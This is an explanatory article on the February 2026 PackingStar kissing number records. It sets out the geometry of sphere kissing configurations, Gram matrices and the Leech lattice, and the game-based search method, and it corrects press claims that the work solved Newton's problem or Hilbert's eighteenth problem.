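# PackingStar and the kissing number records announced in February 2026

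## What is the kissing number, and what counts as a record?

In February 2026, researchers at Peking University, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science (SAIS) and Fudan University announced kissing number records in every dimension from 25 to 31. They said their computer system, PackingStar, which learns by trial and reward, had found larger arrangements of touching spheres than any known before. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also reports records for related problems in which the spheres must be further apart.

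The kissing number of n-dimensional space, written K(n), is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The name comes from billiards, where balls "kiss" when they touch. In two dimensions the spheres are circles, and six pennies fit snugly around a seventh (Quanta Magazine, 2025), so K(2) = 6. In three dimensions K(3) = 12, but the fit is loose. If the centres of the twelve outer balls are at the corners of a regular icosahedron, no two of them touch each other. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed the three-dimensional case in 1694, but a full proof that a thirteenth ball cannot fit came only in the 1950s.

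### From touching spheres to angles

If every sphere has radius 1, an outer sphere that touches the central one has its centre exactly 2 units from the central sphere's centre. Outer spheres must not overlap, so their centres must be at least 2 units apart. The centres of the central sphere and two outer spheres form a triangle, with angle θ at the central sphere's centre. By the law of cosines, the squared distance between the outer centres is 4 + 4 − 8 cos θ. This must be at least 4, so cos θ is at most 1/2 and θ is at least 60 degrees. When the two outer spheres touch, the triangle is equilateral and θ is exactly 60 degrees.

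Bockhaus and Glazyrin (2026), in *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers*, derive the same limit for outer balls of any two radii r and r′ around a unit ball. The cosine is at most (1 + r + r′ − rr′)/(1 + r + r′ + rr′), which equals 1/2 when both radii are 1.

So only the directions of the outer spheres matter, and each sphere can be represented by an arrow of length 1, called a unit vector. In n dimensions, a unit vector is a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. To compare two unit vectors, we multiply their matching entries and add the products. The result is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them and is called their cosine below. A kissing configuration is a finite set of unit vectors in which no two different vectors have a cosine above 1/2. Nearly everyone in the field works with the problem in this form, including Cohn and Li (2024) in *Improved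 kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*. Nobody needs to picture 25 dimensions, because the test for overlap uses the same arithmetic there as in the plane.

In five dimensions, for example, there are 40 vectors with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and three equal to 0, because there are ten ways to choose the two nonzero positions and four ways to choose their signs. Each has squared length 2, so dividing by √2 turns it into a unit vector. Any two different vectors on this list have the same nonzero entry in at most one position, so their inner product before the division is at most 1 and their cosine is at most 1/2. Hence 40 spheres can touch a central one in five dimensions. The same construction gives 12 vectors in three dimensions and 24 in four, which are the exact kissing numbers in those dimensions.

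### The Gram matrix

The cosines of a configuration of m vectors form a table with m rows and m columns, called the Gram matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the cosine of the angle between vectors i and j. For the six pennies, the first row is 1, 1/2, −1/2, −1, −1/2, 1/2, and each later row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

A square table of numbers must meet certain conditions to be a Gram matrix. These conditions matter later because Ma and colleagues search among such tables instead of among coordinates.

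The diagonal entries must all be 1, because every vector has length 1 and makes an angle of zero with itself. The table must be symmetric, and for a kissing configuration every entry off the diagonal must be at most 1/2.

The table must also be positive semidefinite, which means that for any numbers c₁, …, cₘ, multiplying each entry by the two numbers for its row and column and adding up the results never gives a negative total. This total is the squared length of the vector c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ, which can't be negative. The condition rules out some tables even though every cosine between different vectors is at most 1/2. For example, three unit vectors can't each point exactly opposite to the other two. All three cosines would be −1, which is within the limit, but the squared length of the vectors' sum would be 3 − 6 = −3.

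Finally, the rank of the table must be at most n. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. In the penny matrix, the third row is the second minus the first, and the remaining rows are also combinations of the first two, so the rank is 2 and the coins fit in a plane. Three unit vectors at right angles to each other have a valid Gram matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but its rank is 3, so they need at least three dimensions.

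Ma and colleagues note that, conversely, any table that satisfies all the conditions belongs to an actual configuration in n dimensions. A positive semidefinite matrix G of rank at most n factors as G = XᵀX, where X has n rows and m columns, and standard procedures compute X. The columns of X are the vectors. They are unique up to a rotation or reflection of the whole set, because the table fixes the distance between every pair of points, and those distances determine the shape of the set. (The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine.) Rotating or reflecting the set makes no difference to the kissing problem.

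### One example or a proof

The 40 vectors in five dimensions show that K(5) is at least 40, which is a lower bound. One example is enough to prove a lower bound, and anyone can verify the example by computing the cosines between pairs of distinct vectors and checking that none exceeds 1/2. An upper bound is a number that no configuration can exceed, so proving one requires an argument that covers every possible configuration.

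In the plane, that argument is short. Neighbouring coins are at least 60 degrees apart and a full turn is 360 degrees, so there can be at most six. A similar argument in space gives a weaker result. Each outer ball can be assigned a round cap on the central sphere, extending 30 degrees from the point of contact, and the caps of different balls cannot overlap. Each cap covers about 6.7 per cent of the surface, so K(3) is at most 14. The best example has 12, and mathematicians took more than two and a half centuries from Newton's day to resolve the difference, because round caps leave gaps between them and it is hard to prove how much space must be wasted.

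The problem is solved in a given dimension when the largest known arrangement equals the proven upper bound. According to Cohn and Li, this has happened in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. Oleg Musin published the proof for dimension 4 in 2008. The proofs for dimensions 8 and 24 date from 1979 and use linear programming. The lowest open dimension is 5, where the best known arrangement has 40 spheres and the upper bound is 44.

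A kissing number record is a new best lower bound, set by exhibiting a valid configuration with more vectors than any earlier one. Checking every pair of vectors is feasible even in the dimensions discussed here. A configuration of 230,000 vectors has about 26 billion pairs, which is a modest job for a computer. Rounding is a bigger problem than size. In most good configurations, many pairs have an inner product of exactly 1/2, and a program that stores numbers as rounded decimals cannot distinguish 1/2 from a slightly larger value, which would mean that two spheres overlap. Researchers therefore use exact arithmetic or prove a limit on the rounding error. Cohn and Li gave a proof that needs no computer, and published their coordinates with a program to check them. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026) has since beaten all seven of the PackingStar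 records in those dimensions by between one and four spheres. It gives explicit error bounds for its coordinates, which were found numerically.

No official body certifies records, so researchers compare their results with *Table of kissing number bounds* (Cohn, 2024), where the mathematician Henry Cohn keeps a list of the best lower and upper bounds in dimensions 1 to 48.

A record can also be limited to configurations with a particular property. Some mathematicians look for the largest configuration in which every cosine is rational, and PackingStar set a record of this kind in 13 dimensions. Its configuration is larger than earlier ones with that property but smaller than the best 13-dimensional configuration without it.

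A record is not necessarily close to the largest possible number of spheres, even when the configuration has no room for another one. In 17 dimensions, for example, John Leech set a record of 5,346 spheres in 1967, and Cohn and Li report a computer check that none of the gaps in his configuration is deep enough for another sphere. They then changed a rule for the signs of the coordinates, so that certain vectors had an odd number of minus signs where Leech's had an even number. The new configuration had as many spheres as the old one, but its gaps had a different shape, and 384 more spheres fitted into them, for a total of 5,730.

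### The Leech lattice

The kissing number in 24 dimensions is 196,560, and it comes from the Leech lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points in which the sum or difference of any two points is also a point of the grid. In the Leech lattice, each point has 196,560 nearest neighbours, all at the same distance. If every point is the centre of a sphere whose radius is half that distance, each sphere touches 196,560 others.

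One can write the neighbours of the central point down quite concretely, scaled so that each has squared length 32:

- 1,104 vectors have two entries equal to 4 or −4 and 22 zeros.
- 97,152 vectors have eight entries equal to 2 or −2, with an even number of minus signs, and 16 zeros. The eight nonzero positions must form one of 759 special sets, chosen so that any two of the sets share at most four positions.
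- 98,304 vectors have one entry equal to 3 or −3 and 23 entries equal to 1 or −1, with signs that follow an error-correcting code known as the Golay code.

Dividing these vectors by √32 gives unit vectors, and the cosine between any two different ones is −1, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 or 1/2. Having only six values in so large a set reflects its symmetry. It also suggests where to search in other dimensions, and PackingStar's designers used this idea.

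Adding a zero to the end of each of the Leech lattice's 196,560 shortest vectors produces a valid configuration in 25 dimensions, with all the spheres around the equator. So K(25) is at least 196,560, and adding more zeros gives the same bound in every higher dimension. The best known configurations in dimensions 25 to 31 all start from this set and improve on it by tilting some of the vectors into the extra dimensions.

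### The bounds before PackingStar

The table gives a selection of the best lower bounds known in 2025, before PackingStar, some of which have since risen. Those for dimensions 25 to 31 come from *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* by Kallal, Kan and Wang (2016). The upper bounds up to dimension 24 are from Cohn and Li's list. Those for dimensions 25 to 30 are Cohn's, obtained by halving figures in Bockhaus and Glazyrin's work on packings of unequal balls, which gives twice Cohn's bound as the older limit for its own problem. Their list ends at dimension 30. PackingStar produces only examples, so its results do not change the upper bounds.

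| Dimension | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 240 | 240 | 1 |
| 11 | 593 | 868 | 1.46 |
| 13 | 1,154 | 2,064 | 1.79 |
| 16 | 4,320 | 7,320 | 1.69 |
| 18 | 7,654 | 16,406 | 2.14 |
| 23 | 93,150 | 122,351 | 1.31 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 1 |
| 25 | 197,048 | 265,006 | 1.34 |
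| 26 | 198,512 | 367,775 | 1.85 |
| 27 | 199,976 | 522,212 | 2.61 |
| 28 | 204,368 | 752,292 | 3.68 |
| 29 | 208,272 | 1,075,991 | 5.17 |
| 30 | 219,984 | 1,537,707 | 6.99 |
| 31 | 232,874 | – | – |

Below dimension 24 the two bounds are mostly within a factor of two of each other, but above it they diverge quickly. From dimension 24 to dimension 30 the lower bound grows by about 12 per cent, while the upper bound rises to nearly eight times the Leech number. Nobody knows which bound is closer to the true kissing number. The lower bounds may well grow slowly more because of the method than the geometry, since every known configuration in this range is the 24-dimensional one with a modest number of spheres added. In 25 dimensions 488 spheres were added, and the gap between the bounds was 67,958.

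Progress in this range had also been slow before PackingStar. Kallal, Kan and Wang improved on bounds from 2011, adding eight spheres in dimension 25 (from 197,040 to 197,048) and about two thousand in dimension 31. They remarked that their constructions were not optimal. A new record in dimensions 25 to 31 is therefore a real advance on earlier constructions, but it can still leave almost the whole gap to the upper bound open.

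### Stricter angle limits

The generalised kissing number K(n, α) is the largest number of unit vectors in n dimensions whose pairwise cosines are all at most α. The ordinary kissing number is the case α = 1/2. A smaller α forces the vectors further apart. The smallest permitted angle is about 70.5 degrees for α = 1/3, 75.5 for 1/4 and 78.5 for 1/5.

These three values can be interpreted in terms of spheres. If two unit spheres touch each other, how many further unit spheres can touch both? The centre of each further sphere forms an equilateral triangle of side 2 with the two given centres, so it lies √3 from their midpoint, at right angles to the line joining them. If two of these new centres are separated by an angle θ, seen from the midpoint, the squared distance between them is 6 − 6 cos θ. This must again be at least 4, so cos θ is at most 1/3.

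In three-dimensional space, the balls that touch both members of a touching pair form a ring around the pair. Each ball takes up 70.5 of the ring's 360 degrees, so the ring holds at most five, which means K(2, 1/3) = 5. The dimension drops from 3 to 2 because the centres of the balls in the ring all lie in the plane halfway between the pair.

The same calculation gives a limit of 1/4 for three spheres that all touch one another, and 1/5 for four. Each sphere added to the central cluster lowers the dimension of the vectors by one. Ma and colleagues call these the double-sphere, triple-sphere and quadruple-sphere kissing problems. In their results, n is the dimension of the vectors, so a bound on K(14, 1/3) applies to spheres in 15-dimensional space.

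A spherical code is a finite set of unit vectors, and mathematicians judge it by the smallest angle between any two of them. A kissing configuration is a spherical code whose smallest angle is at least 60 degrees. For codes with other angles, the usual reference is Cohn's *Table of spherical codes* (2024), which lists the best ones he knows of with up to 1,024 points in up to 32 dimensions.

### What spherical codes are for

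The word "code" comes from communications. Suppose a transmitter sends messages in blocks of n numbers, and every block carries the same total energy. Each block is then a vector of fixed length in n dimensions, and the set of permitted signals is a spherical code. Noise shifts the vector, and the receiver picks the permitted signal closest to what arrived. If the signals are at least 60 degrees apart, the receiver picks correctly whenever noise turns the vector by less than 30 degrees. A larger angle tolerates more noise, and a larger number of signals carries more information per block, so the designer wants as many vectors as possible for a given angle. Similar problems arise in mobile communications and satellite navigation, according to *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a news item from the Finnish information-technology institute HIIT.

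A new record in high dimensions may have little practical value, because the information in a block grows only with the logarithm of the number of signals. A code using the 196,560 Leech vectors carries about 17.6 bits in a block of 24 numbers, and a code with 2 per cent more vectors would carry about 0.03 bits more. In 25 dimensions, eight extra vectors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

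## What was announced in February 2026, and did it answer Newton's question?

Newton's question was about three-dimensional space, and mathematicians settled it in the 1950s. The February 2026 announcement was about much higher dimensions, where Ma and colleagues raised the lower bounds on the kissing numbers but did not find their exact values. Some of the coverage wrongly said that PackingStar had solved Newton's problem, and several other claims in the press are wrong or too broad.

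### From preprint to press

Ma and colleagues posted the first version of their preprint in November 2025, and its abstract already listed records in dimensions 25 to 31. The main results were public for about three months before most people heard of them. Version 3 was online by 11 February 2026. *Kissing Number Breakthrough*, a page on the academic careers website AcademicJobs, dates the announcement to 14 February. The page is a weak source on the mathematics (it connects the kissing number in 8 dimensions with the Leech lattice, which is 24-dimensional), but its date fits the rest of the coverage. On 15 February the news site Huanqiu carried an article by the reporter Wang Chun from Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

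The size of the improvement varied widely between dimensions. In 25 dimensions the new configuration had 197,056 vectors, eight more than the old record. In 31 dimensions the new one had 238,350 vectors, an increase of 5,476, or about 2.4 per cent. AcademicJobs also reported that the system had found over 6,000 new structures. Most of these were not records, and the count is hard to compare with the earlier literature because it depends on which arrangements are treated as different.

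Ma and colleagues later replaced version 3 with a much longer text that has a different emphasis. They now say that mathematicians had been studying isolated record configurations, and that the proper object of study is the wider "extremal configuration space" to which those records belong. They treat the search for larger configurations as a way of exploring that space. The new abstract emphasizes the structure of what the system found, including a spherical code connected with the Fischer group Fi22, one of 26 exceptional finite groups that belong to none of the regular families. It also mentions breakthroughs by mathematicians that built on PackingStar's results, so it can't be the text that reporters had in February.

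According to the revised abstract, the work improved 15 bounds on kissing numbers and their generalisations, and the old bounds had held for decades. The second claim is wrong for the ordinary kissing numbers, because Kallal, Kan and Wang's bounds were only nine years old when the first preprint appeared.

All of these versions are preprints, which researchers post themselves, and their dates show when the team released its claims. Formal publication matters less for a new lower bound than for a long proof, because anyone who has the vectors can check them. Peer review matters more for the accompanying claims, such as how old a record was or how much a new method explains.

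### Records in thirteen dimensions?

Wang (2026), in *人工智能助力 中国团队攻克经典数学难题* (roughly, "AI helps a Chinese team conquer a classic mathematical problem"), reported that PackingStar had set records in dimensions 12, 13, 14, 17, 20, 21 and 25 to 31. The article's wording is more precise than its headline, describing the records as "kissing numbers and generalised kissing numbers". This is accurate, but a reader who does not know the second term may think all thirteen are kissing number records, when only seven are.

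The seven are in dimensions 25 to 31. The record in dimension 13 is the one limited to rational cosines. The remaining results are for stricter angle limits, which allow far fewer vectors. In 12 dimensions, for example, PackingStar's 81 vectors with no cosine above 1/4 set a lower bound for that limit, whereas a configuration from 1971 gives a lower bound of 840 for the ordinary problem.

The list is especially confusing for dimensions 14, 17, 20 and 21, because other people had recently set ordinary kissing number records there. Mikhail Ganzhinov of Aalto University in Finland holds the record in dimension 14, which he raised from 1,606 to 1,932, and Cohn and Li raised the records in dimensions 17 through 21. PackingStar did not beat any of these records in February 2026.

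### Seven advances in fifty years

Wang also wrote that the field had seen only seven substantive advances in the past 50 years, but did not name them. The table, which is incomplete, lists ten from the 50 years before PackingStar.

| Year | Advance |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Exact kissing numbers in dimensions 8 and 24 |
| 1998 | Larger configurations in many dimensions between 32 and 128 |
| 1999 | Larger configurations in dimensions 13 and 14 |
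| 2003 | Exact kissing number in dimension 4 (published in 2008) |
| 2008 | Better upper bounds in several dimensions |
| 2011 | Larger configurations in dimensions 25 to 31 |
| 2016 | Larger configurations in dimensions 25 to 31 |
| 2022 | Larger configurations in dimensions 10, 11 and 14 |
| 2024 | Larger configurations in dimensions 17 to 21 |
| 2025 | A larger configuration in dimension 11 |

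Leaving out the upper bounds and a couple of the other entries could reduce the count from ten to seven, so the figure is not absurd, but it depends on what counts as substantive. Counting improved bounds instead of papers gives a much higher total. The four most recent entries raised the lower bound 16 times: seven times in 2016, three in 2022, five in 2024 and once in 2025. Progress was slow but had been speeding up before PackingStar, and half of the entries date from 2011 or later.

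HIIT made a similar claim about Ganzhinov's three bounds, the 2022 entry in the table, presenting them as the end of a 20-year drought. That is about right for dimensions below 24, where the previous improvement dated from 1999, but dimensions 25 to 31 saw two rounds of improvement between 1999 and 2022.

In the fifteen years before PackingStar, two groups had each improved the records in all seven dimensions from 25 to 31 in a single paper. This is relevant to Wang's statement that continuous progress across so many dimensions is extremely rare in the 300-year history of the problem. Records in these dimensions tend to improve together because they share the Leech lattice as a starting point, and a better way of modifying its vectors often helps in several dimensions at once. PackingStar's seven records there are therefore less independent than records in, say, dimensions 10, 14 and 17 would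 be.

### The first systematic AI breakthrough

According to Wang, PackingStar is the first systematic AI breakthrough in high-dimensional combinatorial geometry and coding theory. Whether this is true depends almost entirely on the word "systematic". AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, had already set a kissing number record in 2025, when it found 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than Ganzhinov had. In 2023 an earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, set a record in a neighbouring field by finding an unusually large cap set, a set of points in a finite grid with no three in a line. Cap sets are a standard problem in high-dimensional combinatorics and have close ties to coding theory.

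Wang does mention AlphaEvolve, but only as a system that improved the bound in a single dimension, 11, by a method that is hard to generalise. The comparison is fair for kissing numbers, since PackingStar improved bounds in seven dimensions. But calling AlphaEvolve's method hard to generalise is odd, because DeepMind's researchers applied it to dozens of unrelated mathematical problems, while Ma and colleagues built PackingStar for kissing numbers and closely related problems. A narrower version of Wang's claim holds up well, namely that no AI system before PackingStar had improved ordinary kissing number bounds in more than one dimension.

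Wang also credits the project with a new way for people and machines to do research together. That claim depends on how they divided the work, not on the number of records.

### "Solving" a problem that Newton posed

Some English-language reports claimed more than Wang did. One correctly said in its headline that Chinese scientists had pushed the limits of a 300-year-old problem, but its text said that they had used PackingStar to solve the problem and that Isaac Newton had posed it. The same report acknowledged that the answer was already known in three dimensions, the only case Newton is supposed to have discussed.

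Reporters had made the same mistake about a human mathematician. HIIT announced Ganzhinov's three results as new bounds, but Popular Science then covered them under the headline *Human outsmarts Google DeepMind AI, solving centuries-old ‘kissing problem’*. Ganzhinov had found larger configurations in three different dimensions, and the kissing number is still unknown in all three.

Ma and colleagues make the link with Newton themselves, opening their abstract by saying that he first studied the kissing number problem in 1694. Zhao (2026), in *浙江大学联合阿里云发起国内首个AI自主科研挑战*, reported on a challenge in which Zhejiang University and Alibaba Cloud set an AI system to work on kissing numbers for 72 hours. Zhao attached the 1694 date to the general question, writing that Newton and Gregory had raised the problem that year and that it asks how many equal spheres fit around one in N-dimensional space.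 Newton and Gregory can hardly have raised it in that form, because mathematicians only began to develop the geometry of more than three dimensions in the 1840s.

### What Newton and Gregory discussed

David Gregory was a Scottish mathematician and astronomer who held a chair at Oxford. In May 1694 he visited Newton in Cambridge, where they discussed the stars, among other subjects. Quanta Magazine describes the conversation as poorly recorded and possibly apocryphal. The surviving notes are Gregory's, and they concern how many stars there should be of each brightness.

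If all stars are equally bright in themselves and spread evenly through space, with the sun as one of them, then the brightest stars in our sky are the nearest ones. If each star also sits at the centre of an equal-sized ball of space, the nearest stars are those whose balls touch the sun's. To predict the number of stars of the first magnitude, we therefore need to know how many equal balls can touch a central one. The next layer of balls is about twice as far away, where a sphere has four times the surface area, so it should hold about four times as many.

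Quanta, Wang and AcademicJobs all repeat the usual story that Newton said 12 and Gregory said 13. The documents support this less firmly than they support the date and the subject. Historians usually quote Gregory's notes as giving 13 for the innermost layer of stars, in a passage that reports Newton's reasoning. The notes don't describe the two men defending different numbers, and neither man left a proof. Newton may have argued for 12 without anyone recording it, but much of the story of a 12-versus-13 disagreement comes from later retelling.

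Thirteen was a reasonable guess. Twelve balls leave so much room around the central one that they can roll over its surface and swap places without losing contact with it. The estimate by round caps even allows 14. Pushing the twelve together never opens a gap big enough for another ball, but this is hard to prove.

### Why a thirteenth ball does not fit

Several people published arguments for 12 in the 1870s, but these were incomplete. Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden gave the first full proof. Quanta Magazine dates it to 1952, while Wang and AcademicJobs give 1953, the date mathematicians normally use. The journal volume covers both years, which probably explains the difference.

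In 1956 John Leech, after whom the lattice is named, published a shorter proof. One can follow most of it with a little arithmetic.

Suppose thirteen balls did fit around a central ball of radius 1, and mark the points where they touch it. Seen from its centre, any two of these points are at least 60 degrees apart. Draw an arc on the surface between each pair of points less than about 81.8 degrees apart (the angle whose cosine is 1/7). These arcs cannot cross, so they form a network that divides the surface into regions.

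The smallest triangle that can occur has three sides of 60 degrees and an area of about 0.551. If all the regions are triangles, Leonhard Euler's formula for such networks gives 22 of them for thirteen points, so their total area is at least 12.13. The whole surface has an area of 4π, or about 12.57, which is 0.44 more than this minimum.

Some regions might have more than three sides. A four-sided region replaces two triangles, and Leech showed that it takes up at least 0.23 more area than they would. Two such regions would need at least 0.46 extra, and a single five-sided region, which replaces three triangles, would need 0.57. Both are too much, so the regions are all triangles except possibly for one with four sides.

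The last step is to count the arcs. Leech chose the limit of 81.8 degrees because it makes every corner of every region wider than 60 degrees. At most five arcs can therefore meet at a point, since six corners would need more than a full turn. Thirteen points with at most five arcs each have at most 65 arc ends. A network made only of triangles has 33 arcs, and so 66 ends, one more than is possible. If one region has four sides, there are 32 arcs and 64 ends, so twelve points have five arcs and one has four. Leech finished the proof by showing that no such network exists.

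The margins are only 0.44 of area out of 12.57 and a single arc end, which is why the question stayed open for so long, although the answer seems obvious to many people who try it with oranges. The proof also depends on the surface of an ordinary ball being two-dimensional, so that arcs can cut it into regions. In 25 dimensions the corresponding surface has 24 dimensions and arcs cannot divide it, so mathematicians had to find quite different methods for high dimensions.

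### What the Newton label gets wrong

Newton's question was settled in 1953, so PackingStar did not answer it. PackingStar did not solve the higher-dimensional versions either, because it does not prove upper bounds.

In 25 dimensions, the gap between the lower and upper bounds was 67,958, and PackingStar reduced it by 8. Among dimensions 25 to 30, the largest proportional reduction was in dimension 29, where 1,224 extra vectors closed about 0.14 per cent of the gap. These figures may understate the progress. If the true kissing numbers are close to the known lower bounds, the new vectors covered a larger share of the distance to the true values.

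The label correctly links the two problems. PackingStar's configurations have to meet the same condition as Gregory's balls of space around the sun, and only the number of dimensions has changed. PackingStar improved bounds for a generalisation of a question that goes back to Newton and Gregory, and Wang's phrase about refreshing records is close to that description.

### Hilbert's eighteenth problem

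The team also links the kissing problem to the German mathematician David Hilbert, who published a list of 23 problems for the coming century in 1900. Both Ma and colleagues and Wang describe the kissing problem as the local counterpart of Hilbert's eighteenth. The revised abstract also calls the work an early example of AI-driven progress on a "Hilbert-calibre problem".

Hilbert's eighteenth problem has three parts, none of which is about kissing numbers. The first is whether there are only finitely many essentially different kinds of repeating symmetry in n-dimensional space, and Ludwig Bieberbach proved around 1910 that there are. The second is whether any shape fills space without gaps, but only in patterns whose symmetries can't carry every copy of the shape to every other. Karl Reinhardt found an example in 1928. The third is how to pack infinitely many equal solids, such as spheres,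 as densely as possible. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the densest packing of equal spheres in three dimensions is the one grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. In 2014 he and a large team completed a version of the proof that a computer could check line by line.

The kissing problem can fairly be called a "local" version of this third part. Hilbert's question is about filling the whole of space, while the kissing problem concerns only the immediate neighbours of one sphere. An arrangement that is good for one is often good for the other, and in each of dimensions 8 and 24, a single lattice gives the best answer to both.

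Solving the kissing problem doesn't solve the packing problem, even in three dimensions. If twelve balls sit at the corners of an icosahedron around a central one, the region of space closest to the central ball can be a regular dodecahedron. The ball fills about 75.5 per cent of it, compared with 74 per cent in the grocers' packing. But regular dodecahedra don't fit together without gaps, so this arrangement can't continue through space at the same density. The grocers' packing also has twelve balls around each one, in different positions, so Hales could not have identified the densest packing from a solution to the kissing problem alone.

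Mathematicians proved the kissing numbers in 8 and 24 dimensions in 1979, but the densest packings there remained unproved until 2016, when Maryna Viazovska solved the case of 8 dimensions and then, with four colleagues, the case of 24. Wang cites her 2022 Fields Medal as part of the history of the kissing problem, but she received it for work on packing.

AI systems have since contributed to the packing problem too. In September 2026, Murtagh's *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* reported that OpenAI had broken a 48-year-old barrier in high-dimensional sphere packing. That result is closer to what Hilbert asked than anything PackingStar has found, although it also concerns high dimensions and his question is usually read as one about ordinary space. The records in dimensions 25 to 31 do not improve any bound on packing density, because an arrangement of spheres around a single centre does not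 by itself give a packing of all of space. The phrase "local analogue of Hilbert's eighteenth problem" correctly describes the kissing problem, but Hilbert never put the problem on his list, so "Hilbert-calibre" is the team's own estimate of its importance.

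## How does PackingStar turn sphere arrangements into a matrix game?

PackingStar builds a configuration by filling in its Gram matrix. At each step it adds one vector as a new row and column, which contain the vector's cosines with all the earlier vectors. It chooses these cosines from a short list set in advance. The game uses no coordinates, although one can compute them from the finished matrix.

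In 13 dimensions, building a Gram matrix requires choosing only 13 numbers per vector, the same as with coordinates, even though the matrix contains far more numbers than a list of coordinates. PackingStar's 13-dimensional configuration with rational cosines has 1,146 vectors, which makes 14,898 coordinates but 656,085 cosines. Most of the cosines are redundant, because a vector in 13 dimensions is fully determined by its cosines with 13 independent vectors (none of them a combination of the others). All its other cosines can be calculated from those 13.

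### Why cosines and not coordinates?

Ma and colleagues start from the observation that the cosines between vectors in large configurations tend to take only a few different values. For the 196,560 Leech vectors, there are six. Rotating a configuration changes the coordinates of its vectors but not their arrangement or Gram matrix, so a search over Gram matrices wastes no time on rotated copies.

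A finite cosine set also makes the search discrete. If the set has k values, a new vector in n dimensions has at most kⁿ possible combinations of cosines with n independent vectors. PackingStar's 13-dimensional configuration uses six values, which gives 6¹³, or about 13 billion, combinations. A computer can test any of them exactly. If the values are fractions, the calculations involve only fractions, so the computer won't confuse 1/2 with a number slightly above it.

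AlphaEvolve worked with coordinates when it set its 11-dimensional record. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), its users asked it to generate a fixed number of vectors, then placed spheres in those directions. PackingStar's game doesn't require the number of vectors to be fixed beforehand, because the matrix grows until nothing more fits.

Ma and colleagues go further, arguing that coordinate searches are numerically unstable and scale exponentially with dimension, so more computing power cannot solve the problem. They have a fair point about instability, since many pairs in a good configuration sit exactly at the limit. Scaling is a weaker contrast between the methods because kⁿ also grows exponentially, so PackingStar too has to avoid looking at most of the possibilities.

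### Finding the cosine set

Usually nobody knows in advance which cosines a good configuration will contain, so PackingStar runs a preliminary search that does use coordinates. It takes n − 1 of the spheres already placed and looks for a new sphere that touches all of them and the central one. The new sphere's vector x must therefore have length 1 and a cosine of exactly 1/2 with each of the n − 1 chosen vectors.

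The n − 1 cosine conditions are linear equations, which leave one direction free. If p is the shortest vector that satisfies them, and z is a unit vector at right angles to all the chosen vectors, the solutions are

x = p ± √(1 − |p|²) z.

There are normally two of them, one on each side, or none if p is longer than 1. The program does this for every choice of n − 1 existing spheres, collects the free positions, and picks one with a tree search that favours choices leading to larger totals. It repeats this until no new sphere fits, then records which cosines occurred. Ma and colleagues report that the frequencies settle on a discrete set of values.

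In the plane, n − 1 is 1. A new penny must touch the central penny and one other, so it goes 60 degrees to the left or right of that other penny. Repeating this gives the six pennies, and the cosines of the angles between them are 1/2, −1/2 and −1.

In three dimensions, the result depends on the choices made along the way. Two outer balls that touch each other leave a hollow on either side, and if we put a ball in each, the cosine between the two new balls is −1/3. This value occurs in only some arrangements of twelve balls. Suppose six balls form a ring around the central one, with three more above and three below. If the upper three are directly over the lower three, the cosines are −1, −5/6, −1/2, −1/3, 0 and 1/2. Turning the lower three by 60 degrees gives the grocers' arrangement, which has only −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2. A game that uses the second list can never produce the first arrangement,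 even though both have twelve balls.

The preliminary search also misses some arrangements. Each new sphere touches n − 1 earlier ones, so the search cannot build the icosahedral arrangement of twelve spheres, where no two outer spheres touch.

### What the Filler may add

Ma and colleagues define each game by the dimension n, a starting matrix and two cosine sets, C₁ and C₂. They can also add a restriction. In dimensions 25 to 31, for example, they required every vector to come from the Leech lattice. The starting matrix can be very small, or it can be a large block from an earlier game.

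Suppose that the matrix G has m rows. The Filler proposes a column g of m cosines, one for each existing vector. The new matrix has g as its last column and again as its last row, with a 1 in the corner:

| | |
|---|---|
| G | g |
| gᵀ | 1 |

While m is less than n, the Filler can use any entries from C₁ that keep the matrix positive semidefinite and raise its rank by one. The rank condition means each new vector must lie outside the space spanned by the earlier ones. In the plane, for example, a second vector opposite the first would fail because both lie on the same line.

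Once there are n rows, the top-left block of the matrix describes n independent vectors. Ma and colleagues call this block the core, and we can write it as G₀. From here on, the Filler chooses only the first n entries of g, which give the new vector's cosines with the core vectors. If g₁ stands for these entries and g₂ for the rest, then

g₂ = G′G₀⁻¹g₁.

Here G′ is the part of the matrix that contains the cosines between the later vectors and the core vectors, and G₀⁻¹ is the inverse of the core, the matrix that undoes multiplication by G₀.

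To see why this works, write the core vectors as the columns of a square matrix X and the later vectors as the columns of Y. Then G₀ = XᵀX and G′ = YᵀX, and a new vector x has g₁ = Xᵀx. Putting these into the formula gives

G′G₀⁻¹g₁ = YᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀx = Yᵀx,

which is the list of cosines between x and the later vectors. The coordinates in X and Y cancel out, so the program can find g₂ from the Gram matrix alone.

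The same substitution gives the squared length of x as g₁ᵀG₀⁻¹g₁. The Filler must reject g₁ unless this equals 1, because x must be a unit vector. Every entry of g₂ must also belong to C₂. Ma and colleagues can make C₂ the same as C₁, choose a different list, or allow every value up to 1/2. These steps are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can carry out for many candidates at once.

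The first n cosines are a kind of coordinates, measured against the configuration's own vectors instead of perpendicular axes. So this game probably differs from a coordinate search more because it picks cosines from a finite list than because it uses a matrix.

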